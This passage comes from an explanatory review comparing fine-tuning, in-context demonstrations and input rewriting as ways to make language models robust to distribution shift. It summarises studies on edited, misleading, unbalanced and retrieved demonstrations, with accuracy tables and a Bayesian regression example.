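The two studies also measured different things, which is one reason their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Mosbach and colleagues found that training on up to 128 examples raised the larger models' accuracy on HANS, whereas Awadalla and colleagues found that more examples lowered effective robustness. Effective robustness can fall while OOD accuracy rises, if in-distribution accuracy rises faster. Mosbach and colleagues also fine-tuned on few examples and had the model answer in words, which is close to the kind of fine-tuning that Awadalla and colleagues had found most robust.

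### Newer comparisons

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with artificial languages, which no model could have seen in pretraining. Each string consists of short blocks of symbols, such as "3 1" or "1 2 3", joined according to a grammar's fixed rules. The researchers gave 18 open models (0.5 to 13 billion parameters) up to 1,024 valid strings, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. They tested whether each model assigned higher probabilities to new valid strings than to invalid ones, some of which differed from valid strings by only a few symbols.

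Fine-tuning was better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the original. Larger models were better at in-context learning but not at fine-tuning. In-context learning also depended on which symbols the language used, even when the rules were the same.

On MNLI, however, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalised better, as Mosbach and colleagues had. They attribute the disagreements in earlier work to unequal conditions and criticise Awadalla and colleagues for making only two to five passes over the data when fine-tuning. Too little training is unlikely to be the main explanation for Awadalla and colleagues' result, because their best fine-tuned model was far ahead on SQuAD.

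Prompting has a clearer advantage when the model has to draw conclusions from new facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught Gemini 1.5 Flash facts about fictional celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description in training, but in the test the model had to identify the name from the description. After fine-tuning, the model scored near zero, worse than guessing, because it always chose names that had followed a description in training. When given the whole training set in its prompt instead, it scored almost perfectly.

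In-context learning had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on 2,200 short articles about invented categories, which the researchers modelled on real animals and objects. It was moderately better at reversing facts and combining them, but barely better when the only fact the training data gave about a category was the larger category it belonged to.

In these tests the prompted model has the facts in its prompt, while the fine-tuned model has to recall them. Labelling an unfamiliar kind of review is a different problem, so the results don't show that prompting would help the film magazine. They do suggest a way to improve fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model rephrase and reverse the training sentences and, with all the documents in its prompt, write out what followed from them. They then added this text to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set matched in-context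 learning on the celebrity test and often beat it on the other tests. The researchers tested only one model, now several generations old, and mostly used nonsense words, which they think may have made in-context learning harder.

### Demonstrations against no demonstrations

To find out whether demonstrations themselves add robustness, one has to test the same model with and without them, on both ordinary and shifted inputs. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, contains such a test. Its researchers took film-review sentences from SST-2 and automatically rewrote them in the styles of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible and romantic poetry. They tested the models zero-shot, with eight ordinary demonstrations, and with eight demonstrations in the same style as the test. These are the accuracies, in percent, with the four styles averaged:

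| Model | Demonstrations | Ordinary sentences | Restyled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 88.7 | 69.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 90.7 | 72.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Restyled | – | 77.0 |
| GPT-4 | None | 94.4 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 95.9 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4 | Restyled | – | 88.7 |

Ordinary demonstrations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.0 points on ordinary sentences and 2.6 on restyled ones, and GPT-4's by 1.5 and 2.1. Relative degradation barely changed, falling from 21.6% to 20.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 9.2% to 8.5% for GPT-4. The models had become slightly better at the task in general. Restyled demonstrations helped GPT-3.5 much more but gave GPT-4 only one further point. Writing them requires knowing the shift in advance, as does training on perturbed text.

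Si and colleagues found little or no benefit from matching the demonstrations to the test. On six question-answering datasets from new domains, GPT-3 scored an F1 of 77.2 whether the demonstrations came from the original domains or from each new one. On a trivia-style dataset, accuracy was 73.0% with demonstrations from another such dataset and 73.8% with matching ones. They suggest that demonstrations mainly tell the model what the task is, not what the inputs will look like, which would explain why the source hardly matters when the task stays the same. But they did not report zero-shot scores for the new domains, so their result cannot show that demonstrations improved robustness.

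Demonstrations can also change a score without making the answers more reliable. *DecodingTrust* tested GPT-4 on news questions from 2020. It answered 77.4% correctly zero-shot, 84.4% after five similar questions, and 74.7% after five questions about machine learning. Much of the difference came from how often it refused to answer, which was 14.7% of the time zero-shot, 5.6% after similar questions, and 19.4% after the machine learning questions. Of the questions it did answer, it got 90.8%, 89.5%, and 92.7% right, respectively. GPT-3.5 lost accuracy with every set of demonstrations, even the similar ones.

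In *Self-Demos* (2024), GPT-3.5 did better with demonstrations than without them, even on queries unlike the demonstrations. When the model also wrote its own examples, adding the supplied demonstrations raised its score on a tool-use benchmark by about three points but lowered its scores on two mathematics benchmarks by two points and one point.

### Explaining every possible answer

A demonstration without an explanation lets the model copy a superficial pattern. Adding an explanation gives it reasoning to imitate. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, extend this approach with X²-ICL, which explains every possible label, including the wrong ones.

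For each of the eight demonstrations, GPT-4o writes the best case it can for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The prompt shows all three explanations and then the correct label. Given a new premise and hypothesis, the model writes its own three explanations and picks the label with the most valid one. For example, it should choose neutral for the premise "Two cooks are chopping onions" and the hypothesis "The cooks are making soup".

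Honda and Oka tested five models on eight shifted datasets, including HANS, PAWS and three rounds of ANLI, an adversarial inference dataset. They also tested them on SNLI and QQP, which match the demonstrations. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Matching data, plain → all labels explained | Shifted data, plain | Shifted data, correct label explained | Shifted data, all labels explained |
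|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 84.6 | 72.3 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.4 → 81.7 | 74.4 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.1 → 82.8 | 68.7 | 71.4 | 75.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 83.3 → 75.6 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 66.9 → 70.1 | 58.9 | 61.4 | 62.0 |

Explaining all the labels raised accuracy on shifted data by 2 to 7 points but lowered accuracy on matching data for four of the five models. Phi-4 lost more on matching data than it gained on shifted data. Nearly all of GPT-4o's loss was on QQP, where its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 78.9%. Honda and Oka suggest that demonstrations without explanations convey patterns that work only on matching data, and that explanations lead the model away from those patterns.

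Some of the improvement comes from letting the model reason before it answers. On the three ANLI sets, GPT-4o averaged 64.4% with plain demonstrations and 70.9% with demonstrations that explained every label. When Honda and Oka kept the plain demonstrations but told the model to think step by step, it averaged 68.8%, about two thirds of the gain. Asking it to consider reasons for every label, without showing it how, did no better. The remaining two points therefore seem to depend on the worked explanations. Models that reason by default may have less to gain. DeepSeek-R1, the only such model tested, gained just 0.6 points from explanations of every label instead of only the correct one.

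Honda and Oka's examples suggest that considering all the labels leads GPT-4o to infer more from the text. One question depended on when an American footballer's career had ended. When the demonstrations explained only the correct label, GPT-4o answered "neutral" because the text did not state the date. When it considered all the labels, it worked out the date from other details. This tendency to infer also sometimes led it to use outside knowledge that the task did not allow.

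Choosing better demonstrations helped less than explaining every label. For each input, one method selects demonstrations that are similar to the input but different from each other, drawing on as many as 44,000 labelled examples. With it, GPT-4o averaged 73.4% on the shifted data, though it did beat the explanations on PAWS, by 72.3% to 70.9%. Explaining every label also requires a fixed, fairly short list of labels, and the model has to write much more text for each answer.

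### Rewriting the input

Demonstrations can also help a fine-tuned model indirectly, by showing an LLM how to rewrite inputs into the kind of text that model handles well. Suppose the film magazine's classifier receives the post "ngl this slaps". Given a few of the magazine's old reviews, an LLM could rewrite the post as "I have to admit that this film is excellent", which the classifier is more likely to label correctly.

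In the version tested by O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, a 7-billion-parameter LLM sees 16 unlabelled training examples and writes four new versions of each input. The classifier then labels the original and the four rewrites. For BERT, the researchers average the five sets of probabilities, and for models that generate the label as text, they take a majority vote. Pooling reduces the damage from a single bad rewrite, and nobody has to retrain the classifier. These are BERT's accuracies, in percent, and those of the rewriting LLM when it did the task itself:

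| Task | BERT, ordinary data | BERT, shifted data | LLM alone, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.4 → 90.9 | 52.1 → 57.2 | 50.6 |
| Toxicity | 88.5 → 91.5 | 53.9 → 61.1 | 71.8 |
| News topic | 94.4 → 93.5 | 88.6 → 89.7 | 80.5 |

Across the three tasks, LLM rewriting raised accuracy on shifted data by 4.5 points for BERT and 2.7 points for T5, a larger fine-tuned model. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for Falcon-7B, an LLM that did the tasks with 16 demonstrations. For BERT, back-translation raised accuracy by 2.9 points, while inserting or substituting words slightly lowered it. On toxicity, using the rewriting LLM directly would have worked better than using BERT.

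Rewriting every input takes a lot of compute, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried rewriting only the inputs on which BERT had low confidence. On sentiment, they rewrote 57% of the shifted inputs and kept 4.3 of the 5.1 points gained by rewriting all of them. Most of the benefit came from the first two rewrites of each input.

Rewriting a text can change its meaning as well as its style. O'Brien and colleagues' prompt allowed the LLM to change details if necessary, and in toxicity detection the rewriting helped only with non-toxic comments. This may be because the LLM softened insults, which would make the classifier more likely to label any comment harmless.

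Song, Ojo and Curry (2026), in *Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation*, tell the LLM to change only the style and preserve whatever determines the label. For toxicity, it must keep every insult word for word. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the rewriter, this stricter prompt raised BERT's accuracy on shifted sentiment data from 52.1% to 58.6%, while the looser instructions raised it to 54.0%. On toxicity, the stricter prompt raised accuracy from 53.9% to 66.5%, and the looser one to 57.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B as the rewriter, however, the stricter prompt was slightly worse than the looser one for BERT on sentiment.

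The constraints were still needed with a stronger rewriter, GPT-4o. Averaged over seven shifted datasets, BERT scored 57.9% without rewriting, 58.1% with loose rewriting by GPT-4o and 69.4% with constrained rewriting by GPT-4o. More than half of the gain from constrained rewriting came from a single set of adversarially altered comments, where accuracy rose from 30.5% to 76.9%. Without that set, the average gain would be 5.7 points. When a small model rewrites the same set, the paper reports BERT's accuracy as 67.2% in a table but 76.9% in the text.

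Short texts with implied insults were harder to rewrite safely. On ToxiGen, a set of such statements, constrained rewriting by Qwen lowered the average accuracy of three classifiers from 66.0% to 63.0%. A short sentence has little style to change, and a small change of wording can alter what it implies. The small models took 2.6 to 5.6 seconds to produce four rewrites of each input.

Song and colleagues do not include GPT-4o's own accuracy on these tasks in their main results, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-4o was more useful as a rewriter for BERT than it would have been as a replacement.

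## When do correct demonstrations lower accuracy?

Correct demonstrations can lower accuracy when they suggest a rule that fits them but gives the wrong answer to the test question. The harm is greatest in small models and when most demonstrations share the same misleading pattern. Large recent models are mostly unaffected.

### Correct demonstrations and useful ones

Suppose the film magazine's prompt includes the demonstration "I can't say this film is wonderful", followed by "negative". The label is correct, but if most of the demonstrations negate a word of praise, the model may start to treat praise as a sign of a bad review.

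Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, therefore distinguish correctness from utility. A demonstration is correct if its answer is the one that the task requires. Its utility is the difference it makes to the model's error rate on a given set of questions:

utility = error rate without the demonstration − error rate with it

A demonstration's utility is the model's accuracy with it in the prompt minus the accuracy without it, with the other demonstrations kept in place. If the model mislabels 8% of reviews with all eight demonstrations and 6% without one of them, the utility of that one is −2 points. Utility depends on the questions, so the same demonstration can lower accuracy on ordinary reviews and raise it on reviews full of negations.

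Qiu and colleagues explain the harm by treating the prompt as a mixture of evidence from ordinary and edited demonstrations, which the model may weight unequally. If half of the demonstrations are edited and each edited one gets twice the weight of an ordinary one, the edited ones supply two thirds of the evidence. In this account, an edited demonstration has negative utility whenever a larger share of edited evidence raises the error rate. That is nearly true by definition, so the account mainly helps to explain why the same number of edited demonstrations can affect two models differently. The researchers call it an abstraction and not a full account of the mechanism.

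### Replacing demonstrations with edited ones

Their main experiment used 32 demonstrations from SST-2, the set of film-review sentences. The researchers replaced a growing share of them with versions that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, and updated the labels to match. The test questions stayed unedited. As a control, they replaced demonstrations with irrelevant facts such as "The sun rises in the east." An instruction to do sentiment analysis accompanied every demonstration, so the model always knew the task. These are average accuracies over 100 random choices of demonstrations, in percent:

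| Model | No demonstrations | Original | Half edited | All edited | All irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
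| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Llama-3.1 8B lost 33 percentage points of accuracy when all its demonstrations were edited. (The paper's text gives its starting score as 98.2%, but that is the zero-shot score.) Of the 15 models in the full experiment, 12 ended up below their zero-shot accuracy, seven of them by more than a point. Most of the loss occurred when edited demonstrations greatly outnumbered the originals. When half the demonstrations were edited, no model lost more than five points.

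Irrelevant sentences did much less harm, so the edited demonstrations must have misled most of the models. Llama-2 7B is a partial exception. It lost 14 points with irrelevant sentences and 43 with edited demonstrations, so about a third of that 43-point loss could come from having no helpful examples. At least in small numbers, edited demonstrations also did less harm when their wording differed more from the originals.

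Larger models were usually more stable, but Llama-2 13B kept 97.3% accuracy with all demonstrations edited, while Llama-2 70B fell to 87.6%. The test is easy and narrow. Every zero-shot score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 110, which suggests that the test set has only 110 sentences, and every edit the paper quotes changes "can say" to "can't say".

### Do edited demonstrations help with edited questions?

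Edited demonstrations would be a remedy for distribution shift if they helped with questions edited in the same way. Qiu and colleagues tested this with the same prompts and edited test sentences. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | No demonstrations | Original | Half edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 93.6 | 62.6 | 79.0 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 81.8 | 80.8 | 91.9 | 95.8 |
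| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 90.5 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.1 | 80.2 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 39.1 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 74.1 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

Edited demonstrations were better than the originals for 11 of the 15 models. But six of the 15, including Llama-3.1 8B and the smallest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, would have done better with no demonstrations.

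The original demonstrations were correct and ordinary, yet they lowered accuracy on edited questions for 11 of the 15 models. Qwen2.5 32B fell from 79.1% to 37.3%. It may have learned from the demonstrations that "wonderful" means positive, and then ignored the "can't" that negated it. In *DecodingTrust*, by contrast, ordinary demonstrations slightly raised GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's accuracy on restyled sentences. Restyling a sentence doesn't change the link between "wonderful" and praise, whereas negation reverses it.

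Large models did well with a mix of original and edited demonstrations. With half of its demonstrations edited, Qwen2.5 32B scored 90.5% on edited questions and still scored 100% on the originals. Qwen2.5 72B scored 99.3% and 99.7%, respectively. A developer who expects many negated sentences could therefore include some in the prompt with little loss of accuracy on the originals. But mixing fails for some of the small models that handle the shift worst.

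### Logic and arithmetic

Qiu and colleagues also tested edits that leave the answer unchanged. For logic problems, they added distracting facts to the demonstrations and shuffled the premises, but kept the worked reasoning the same. On the hardest problems, Qwen2.5 14B scored 74.5% with eight original demonstrations and 67.6% with eight edited ones. Llama-3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, just below its zero-shot score of 53.0%. The scores of the largest recent models barely changed. Qwen3.5 27B fell from 87.1% to 86.6%, and Gemma 4 31B fell from 85.9% to 84.6%. On the easiest problems, even the small models lost almost no accuracy.

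Most models still scored higher with edited demonstrations than with none. Qwen2.5 14B scored only 56.5% zero-shot, so the edits removed a little over a third of the accuracy it gained from demonstrations. But Gemma 4 31B scored 87.3% zero-shot, so even the original demonstrations slightly lowered its accuracy.

For arithmetic, the researchers added irrelevant numbers to the demonstrations, such as the weight of some marbles when the question was how many there were. They tested only Llama-2 models. On the more complex problems, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B models did not get worse. On the simple problems, the 70B model's accuracy fell by six points, while the 13B model's did not fall.

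Demonstrations like these may be more useful when the questions also contain irrelevant details. *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable* (Schoch and Ji, 2025), a survey of research on demonstrations, cites evidence that examples with irrelevant details can teach a model to ignore them. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports that irrelevant numbers in mathematics problems mislead capable commercial models as well as small open ones, usually into solving the wrong problem.

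### The order of the demonstrations

Small models can also be sensitive to the position of misleading demonstrations. Llama-2 7B scored 72.9% when Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of the 32 sentiment demonstrations at random, but 58.1% when the 28 edited ones came last, nearest the question. The researchers conclude that small models rely heavily on the last part of the prompt.

The other small models tested don't follow this pattern. With 24 edited demonstrations, Llama-3.1 8B scored 97.1% when they came last and 83.4% when they came first. With 28 edited demonstrations, Qwen2.5 3B scored 98.9% when they came last and 93.1% when they were placed at random. No position is best for every small model, and position hardly matters for large ones. Llama-3.1 70B scored at least 99.9% with every arrangement.

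### Demonstrations that fit two rules

Even unedited demonstrations can leave the intended rule unclear. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) gave ten models eight examples of turning a statement into a question. One statement was "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn", which becomes a question when "have" moves to the front. A model could learn to move either the main clause's auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, because both rules fit all the examples.

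The rules produced different questions from the test sentences. For "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", the correct question starts with "Haven't", but the simpler rule produces one that starts with "Have". Eight of the ten models did well on new sentences like the examples, but their accuracy on these harder sentences varied widely.

Some mistakes did not come from the demonstrations. When a model formed a question incorrectly, it had usually moved whichever auxiliary was not negated. The demonstrations contradicted this rule, since half their verbs were negated. The models seem to have had this tendency already, and eight examples were too few to correct it. On a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, the mistakes were consistent with the demonstrations. The models often made the verb agree with the nearest noun instead of its subject,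 a rule that gave the correct verb form in every example.

Mueller and colleagues then tested the models on HANS with eight demonstrations from MNLI. They also tried adding an explanation to each demonstration that named the subjects, verbs and objects of the two sentences. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Entailed pairs, plain → explained | Non-entailed pairs, plain → explained |
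|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 → 99 | 82 → 2 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72 → 97 | 91 → 57 |
| GPT-4 | 97 → 97 | 64 → 58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 94 → 98 | 68 → 51 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 89 → 68 | 69 → 79 |

Mueller and colleagues' explanations lowered accuracy on non-entailed pairs for eight of the ten models, and GPT-3 began to answer "yes" to almost everything. These explanations described the grammar of the two sentences but not why it determined the answer, so a model could imitate the description and still answer by word overlap. Honda and Oka found that explanations improve accuracy under shift, but theirs gave reasons for each possible label.

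The experiment has no zero-shot scores on HANS, so we cannot tell whether the plain demonstrations increased the models' reliance on shortcuts or just failed to correct it. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

### Uneven labels and telling lengths

The mix of labels in a set of demonstrations can also mislead a model. If eight of the magazine's ten example reviews are positive, the model may lean towards "positive". In *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?*, Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2023) measured this effect by varying the mix in steps of 10 percentage points, from all "no" to all "yes". They calculated the share of mixes for which a model's F1 stayed within 10% of its best.

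On yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, Falcon-40B stayed within that range for 10 of the 11 mixes when the prompt also contained an instruction describing the task. Without the instruction, it did so for only six. The drops came mainly when nearly all the demonstrations had the same label. Larger models were generally steadier, but a task with three labels was harder for all of them. On tweets about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory, Falcon-40B with instructions stayed within the range for only eight of 15 mixes.

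A consistently mediocre model can score well on the share of acceptable mixes, as it can on relative degradation. On RTE, adding an instruction raised OpenLlama-13B's share of acceptable mixes from 82% to 91% but lowered its average F1 from 0.66 to 0.62. Balancing the labels does not consistently improve accuracy or make the order of the demonstrations matter less, according to Schoch and Ji's survey.

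The length of the examples can be misleading too. If the magazine happens to choose short positive reviews and long negative ones, the model may treat length as a clue to the label. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) took demonstrations with one label from the shortest texts in a dataset and those with the other label from the longest. Five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters then did worse on test examples whose length didn't match that of the demonstrations with the same label.

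The effect generally appeared at about eight demonstrations and grew with more, up to 32. Adding demonstrations therefore gives a model more chances to learn a spurious feature as well as a robust one. On HANS, an average length difference of about three words was enough to cause the effect. Model size made no consistent difference among OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Choosing the longest and shortest texts is close to a worst case, so choosing demonstrations at random should usually do much less harm.

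The same sensitivity can also be useful. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned models on 200 examples with a length bias, then gave them 16 demonstrations with the opposite bias. The demonstrations counteracted the learned bias without further training.

### Retrieved demonstrations

A system can retrieve the labelled examples most similar to each question and use them as demonstrations, instead of showing the same ones every time. In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) compared retrieved demonstrations with randomly chosen ones, mainly using Llama-2 7B on six classification datasets. They measured attack success rate, which is the same as relative degradation.

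Under three attacks that altered the question with typos or replacement words, relative degradation averaged 59.0% with random demonstrations and 54.1% with the best of three retrieval methods. Average accuracy on clean questions also rose, from 79.9% to 82.6%, so a lower clean score does not explain the smaller degradation. Yu and colleagues suggest that similar examples provide relevant context that makes up for the damaged words. The remaining degradation is still severe, even for deliberate attacks.

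Models may rely too heavily on retrieved demonstrations. When an attack altered the demonstrations instead of the question, relative degradation was 24.1% with random demonstrations and between 27.7% and 31.5% with retrieved ones. Filling half the pool with unrelated examples had little effect with either selection method, which is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' control, where irrelevant sentences had a weak effect.

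Yu and colleagues also added attacked examples to the pool, so that a question with typos could retrieve demonstrations with typos. They report that this reduced attack success by 15% while maintaining accuracy on clean questions. This form of data augmentation needs no training, but it does require examples of the attack.

### A solved problem before its altered version

The most similar example can mislead a model if a small change to the question calls for a different method. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested this with 279 difficult problems from American school mathematics competitions. Doctoral students wrote two altered versions of each problem, a simple one that has a new answer but can be solved by the same method, and a hard one that looks just as similar to the original but needs a different, more difficult method. A similarity search given a hard version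 nearly always finds the original first, so a system that retrieves demonstrations would tend to show the model the original problem and its unsuitable method.

One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in order, and the problem asks for the probability that the first and third presenters both sat next to the second, which is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12 to the hard version even without a demonstration.

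The researchers tested 18 models zero-shot and then with the original problem and its solution as a demonstration. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent, and the number of hard problems on which a model's answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong:

| Model | Simple version, without → with | Hard version, without → with | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
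| o1-mini | 95.0 → 95.0 | 78.5 → 78.5 | 24 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.0 → 94.6 | 78.1 → 79.2 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 → 77.1 | 39.4 → 43.0 | 41 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4 → 83.2 | 38.7 → 49.5 | 57 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 51.6 → 57.0 | 27.2 → 26.9 | 31 | 32 |

Seeing the original problem with its solution improved nearly every model's accuracy on the simple versions, often by a lot. On the hard versions, most models gained less than five points, because new mistakes offset much of the improvement. *MATH-Perturb* also counts the changes in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a benchmark that varies the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, as simple.

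Huang, Guo and colleagues attribute the new mistakes to models being misled by the demonstration. Some of these mistakes are probably due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In 20 zero-shot attempts at one hard problem, o1-mini was right 75% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the round-table problem in half of its attempts. Comparing two zero-shot runs would show how many answers change without any demonstration. Chance would also account for some of the changes from wrong to right. All 18 models date from 2024 or earlier, and models have since become far better at mathematics, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models would be misled.

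The researchers also gave 15 of the models a random solved problem from the same branch of mathematics. On the hard versions, this correct but unrelated demonstration made 13 of them less accurate than they were zero-shot. GPT-4o fell from 39.4% to 37.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 56.6% to 52.0%. The solved original, though potentially misleading, led to higher accuracy than the random problem for all but one model. The models may have lost accuracy because they copied the demonstration's brief style and reasoned less carefully than they would have on their own.

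## How much depends on pretraining?

Both remedies depend heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. Added examples help little if the model can already handle the shift, and a few demonstrations may not be enough to change its answers if pretraining included nothing similar.

Suppose the film magazine's model was pretrained on so many misspellings that it already treats "suberb" like "superb". Adding misspelled reviews to the fine-tuning data will then make little difference. But if reviewers start using a slang word coined last month, the model has to infer its meaning from the prompt alone.

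### What pretraining already provides

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT and similar models with older kinds of text model on seven datasets. The pretrained models lost much less accuracy under distribution shift. More varied pretraining data could improve robustness further, but larger models were not always more robust.

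In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a harder benchmark, BOSS, from 20 datasets. Five established methods for improving robustness did not significantly improve on ordinary fine-tuning. Small fine-tuned models did better on in-distribution data, while LLMs given in-context demonstrations did better on out-of-distribution data.

The models in both studies are now old, but the LLMs that Wu and colleagues tested in 2025 also generally lost accuracy as passages became less similar to their training text.

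Augmentation also helps less when a model is better pretrained. Random word edits helped older networks but barely helped RoBERTa, and CAD's small benefit for BERT on MNLI disappeared with RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text.

### A prior in one dimension

A simple statistical model shows how earlier experience can help with familiar tasks and hurt on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a predictor has to estimate the slope w of a line through the origin from noisy examples, y = wx + noise, where the noise has variance 1. The slopes in its past experience followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution is its prior, which is what it assumes before seeing any examples.

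The predictor now sees four examples, all at x = 1. Bayes' rule combines them with the prior to give

estimated slope = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄) / (4 + 1)

On average, the estimate is 4/5 of the true slope, so it misses a slope of 1 by 0.2 and a slope of 10 by 2. These are the mean squared errors, compared with those of a predictor that has no prior and simply averages the four answers:

| True slope | Prior, no examples | Prior, four examples | No prior, four examples |
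|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.16 | 0.25 |

The prior improves the estimate for any true slope between −1.5 and 1.5 and makes it worse outside that range. At a slope of 0, the predictor is already right without examples, so the noise in them only adds error. At a slope of 10, the examples help a lot, but four are too few. With forty examples, the estimate is on average 40/41 of the true slope, or about 0.24 below 10.

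Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, give the general formula. If a model learns from many regression problems whose slopes follow a normal distribution around zero, the prediction that minimises its squared error is

prediction = xᵀ(XᵀX + σ²Σ⁻¹)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here x is the new input, X and y contain the example inputs and their answers, σ² is the variance of the noise, and Σ describes how the slopes varied in training. In the one-dimensional case, XᵀX is 4 and σ²Σ⁻¹ is 1, so the formula divides by 5.

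A normal prior gives every slope some probability, so enough examples can always overcome it. But a predictor limited to slopes of −1, 0 and 1 would settle on 1 when the true slope was 10, however many examples it was given.

### Regression in a prompt

Researchers can't easily tell which tasks were in an LLM's pretraining data, so some train small transformers (the type of network behind BERT and most LLMs) from scratch on regression problems, where they control all the data.

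Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on prompts made of numbers. Each prompt contained inputs with 20 coordinates and their answers, all from one randomly chosen linear function, followed by a new input whose answer the model had to predict. A new prompt could use a function the model had never seen, so the model had to work out the function's 20 slopes from the examples.

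Always answering zero gives a squared error of 1 on this measure. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard method for such problems, needs 20 examples to find the slopes exactly. Memorization could not explain the result, because even the closest of the 32 million functions used in training would have given an error of about 0.2.

Garg and colleagues then changed the prompts without retraining the model. In one test, they multiplied either the slopes or the inputs by a constant. These are the errors after 40 examples:

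| Multiplied by | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 (no shift) | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0278 |
| Inputs | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |

The model performed well with unfamiliar slopes but badly with inputs much larger or smaller than those in training. It also did worse than least squares when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others.

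Another test resembles a prompt whose demonstrations differ from the question. Garg and colleagues kept each coordinate's sign the same across all the examples but let the new input have any combination of signs. After 40 examples, the model's error was small, at 0.004, but almost seven times its error without the mismatch. Garg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the mismatch did not affect the model.

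Ahuja and Lopez-Paz tested larger shifts in the inputs. They trained transformers on inputs with ten coordinates that each averaged zero, then tested them on inputs whose coordinates each averaged 2 (a "mild" shift) or 4 (a "severe" one). Even the mild shift is large, since it raises the typical length of an input vector from about 3 to 7, and the severe shift raises it to 13.

Under the mild shift, the transformers' errors grew gradually, while those of a simpler kind of network became erratic. Neither could learn from the examples under the severe shift. The models' ranking on ordinary prompts did not predict their ranking under shift.

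A wrong prior about the slopes cannot explain this failure, because the slopes had the same distribution as in training. The formula for the best prediction also stays the same wherever the inputs lie, but the transformers had apparently learned an approximation that worked only near their training inputs. A language model might likewise have learned to judge reviews and still fail on text unlike anything it has processed before.

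### How varied the training tasks were

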